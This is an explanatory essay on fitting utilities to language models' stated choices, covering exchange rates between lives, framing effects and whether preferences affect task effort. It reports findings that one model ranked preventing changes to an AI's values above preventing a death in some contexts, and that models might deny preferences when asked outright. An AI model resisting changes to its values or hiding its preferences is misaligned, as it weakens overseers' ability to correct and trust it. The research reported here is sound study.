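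### Fitting utilities to stated choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. This method doesn't require the training reward or an earlier version of the model.

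They fitted a random-utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next. It has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and follows a bell curve. The probability of choosing x over y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the combined noise (the denominator) is 1, a language model that chooses x 69% of the time has a utility gap of 0.5. If the noise is 2, the same choices imply a gap of 1. As with β, whoever fits the model has to fix the typical noise by convention, and this sets the unit.

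The distances between outcomes also depend on the assumption about noise, but Mazeika and colleagues checked them in one way. They offered models lotteries and compared the fitted utility of each lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires the two to be equal, and they were closer in more capable models. Those models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, under 1% of sampled triples were cyclic.

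### What an exchange rate depends on

The most striking results were exchange rates. In one, GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as highly as one Japanese life. To get such a figure, Mazeika and colleagues ask about different quantities N of each good X and fit a curve to the utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They then find the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. If both curves have the same slope a, the rate is

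$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = \exp\!\left(\frac{b_Y - b_X}{a}\right)$$

The unit of utility cancels, as it does in the value of a commuter's hour, and so does the zero point. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses the same idea with money as one of the goods, inferring a model's willingness to pay from its choices.

The rate depends on how strongly the model responds to numbers. Suppose a model chooses to save one person from country Y over one from country X 69% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5 when the combined noise is 1.

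| Slope a | Chooses ten lives over one from the same country | Lives in X worth one in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 148 |

The preference between the countries is equally mild in every row. A very unequal exchange rate can therefore mean either that the model strongly favours one country or that it barely distinguishes one life from ten. These would be different faults, but someone who saw only the rate couldn't tell them apart.

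If the slopes differ, the rate also changes with the quantity. If the intercepts are equal and the slopes are 1 for X and 0.5 for Y, one life in X is worth one in Y, but ten in X are worth a hundred in Y. A single published figure can therefore only be the rate at one point on the curves or an average over them.

### Changing the question

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't answer that two lives matter equally. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the effect of this constraint by asking GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 of the same countries on a scale. When the scale had a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. When the researchers removed the midpoint, a hierarchy of countries appeared.

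This makes it hard to describe the hierarchy as a strong preference, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o has no preference. A slight preference could disappear whenever a neutral answer is available, and the model may have learned from training that equality is the acceptable answer. Mazeika and colleagues noted that a model might deny such preferences if asked outright. The study with the neutral option also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. A more direct test would offer a choice between ten American lives and one Japanese life, with a neutral option.

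Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these superficial changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. They collected 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes for each model.

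The broad order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Exchange rates between outcomes changed much more. For the median pair, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of about 1.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions in the school essay context, but for none when it had no task. The rank correlation can stay high even when similar outcomes change places, because it covers outcomes as different as nuclear war and receiving a dollar.

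The 2.47 comes from a different measure than Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rate. Trhlik and colleagues give "no change" a utility of zero and divide one outcome's utility by another's. This ratio doesn't depend on the unit, but it becomes unstable when the second outcome is nearly as good as no change. If that outcome's utility falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the ratio grows fivefold even though the model's choices have barely changed. The cases where the ratio varied more than twentyfold are therefore less informative than the median. Some of the variation at the median would also appear by chance, since the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest.

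Asking about money allows a stricter test of consistency. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gives models a description of what a person wants and asks about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model estimates that a room is worth $180 to this person, it shouldn't also predict that they would rather pay $200 than go without. The study finds that no single set of dollar values reproduces the average answers to every type of question. If the person's own preferences do fit a single set of values, the answers to at least one type of question must be wrong. Passing the test wouldn't have shown that the estimates were right, because answers can be consistent with each other and still misjudge the person.

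### Do the utilities predict anything else?

An agent that cares about an outcome should be willing to work for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other language models, which were not told what was at stake, judged the entries.

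| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and larger gaps in utility made no difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing. The second row shows that the models could write better. Their entries got worse when the sponsor would fund a harmful cause, so they did take the cause into account.

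Zhou and Ackerman conclude that fitted utilities don't act as incentives, and that an alarming preference in a choice experiment isn't necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion holds for these tasks. Whatever a model preferred, it might show no effect if it was trained to do equally good work for every user or didn't believe the sponsor was real. Preferences could still affect what a model decides to do, even if they don't affect how well it does it. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study from the same year by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.
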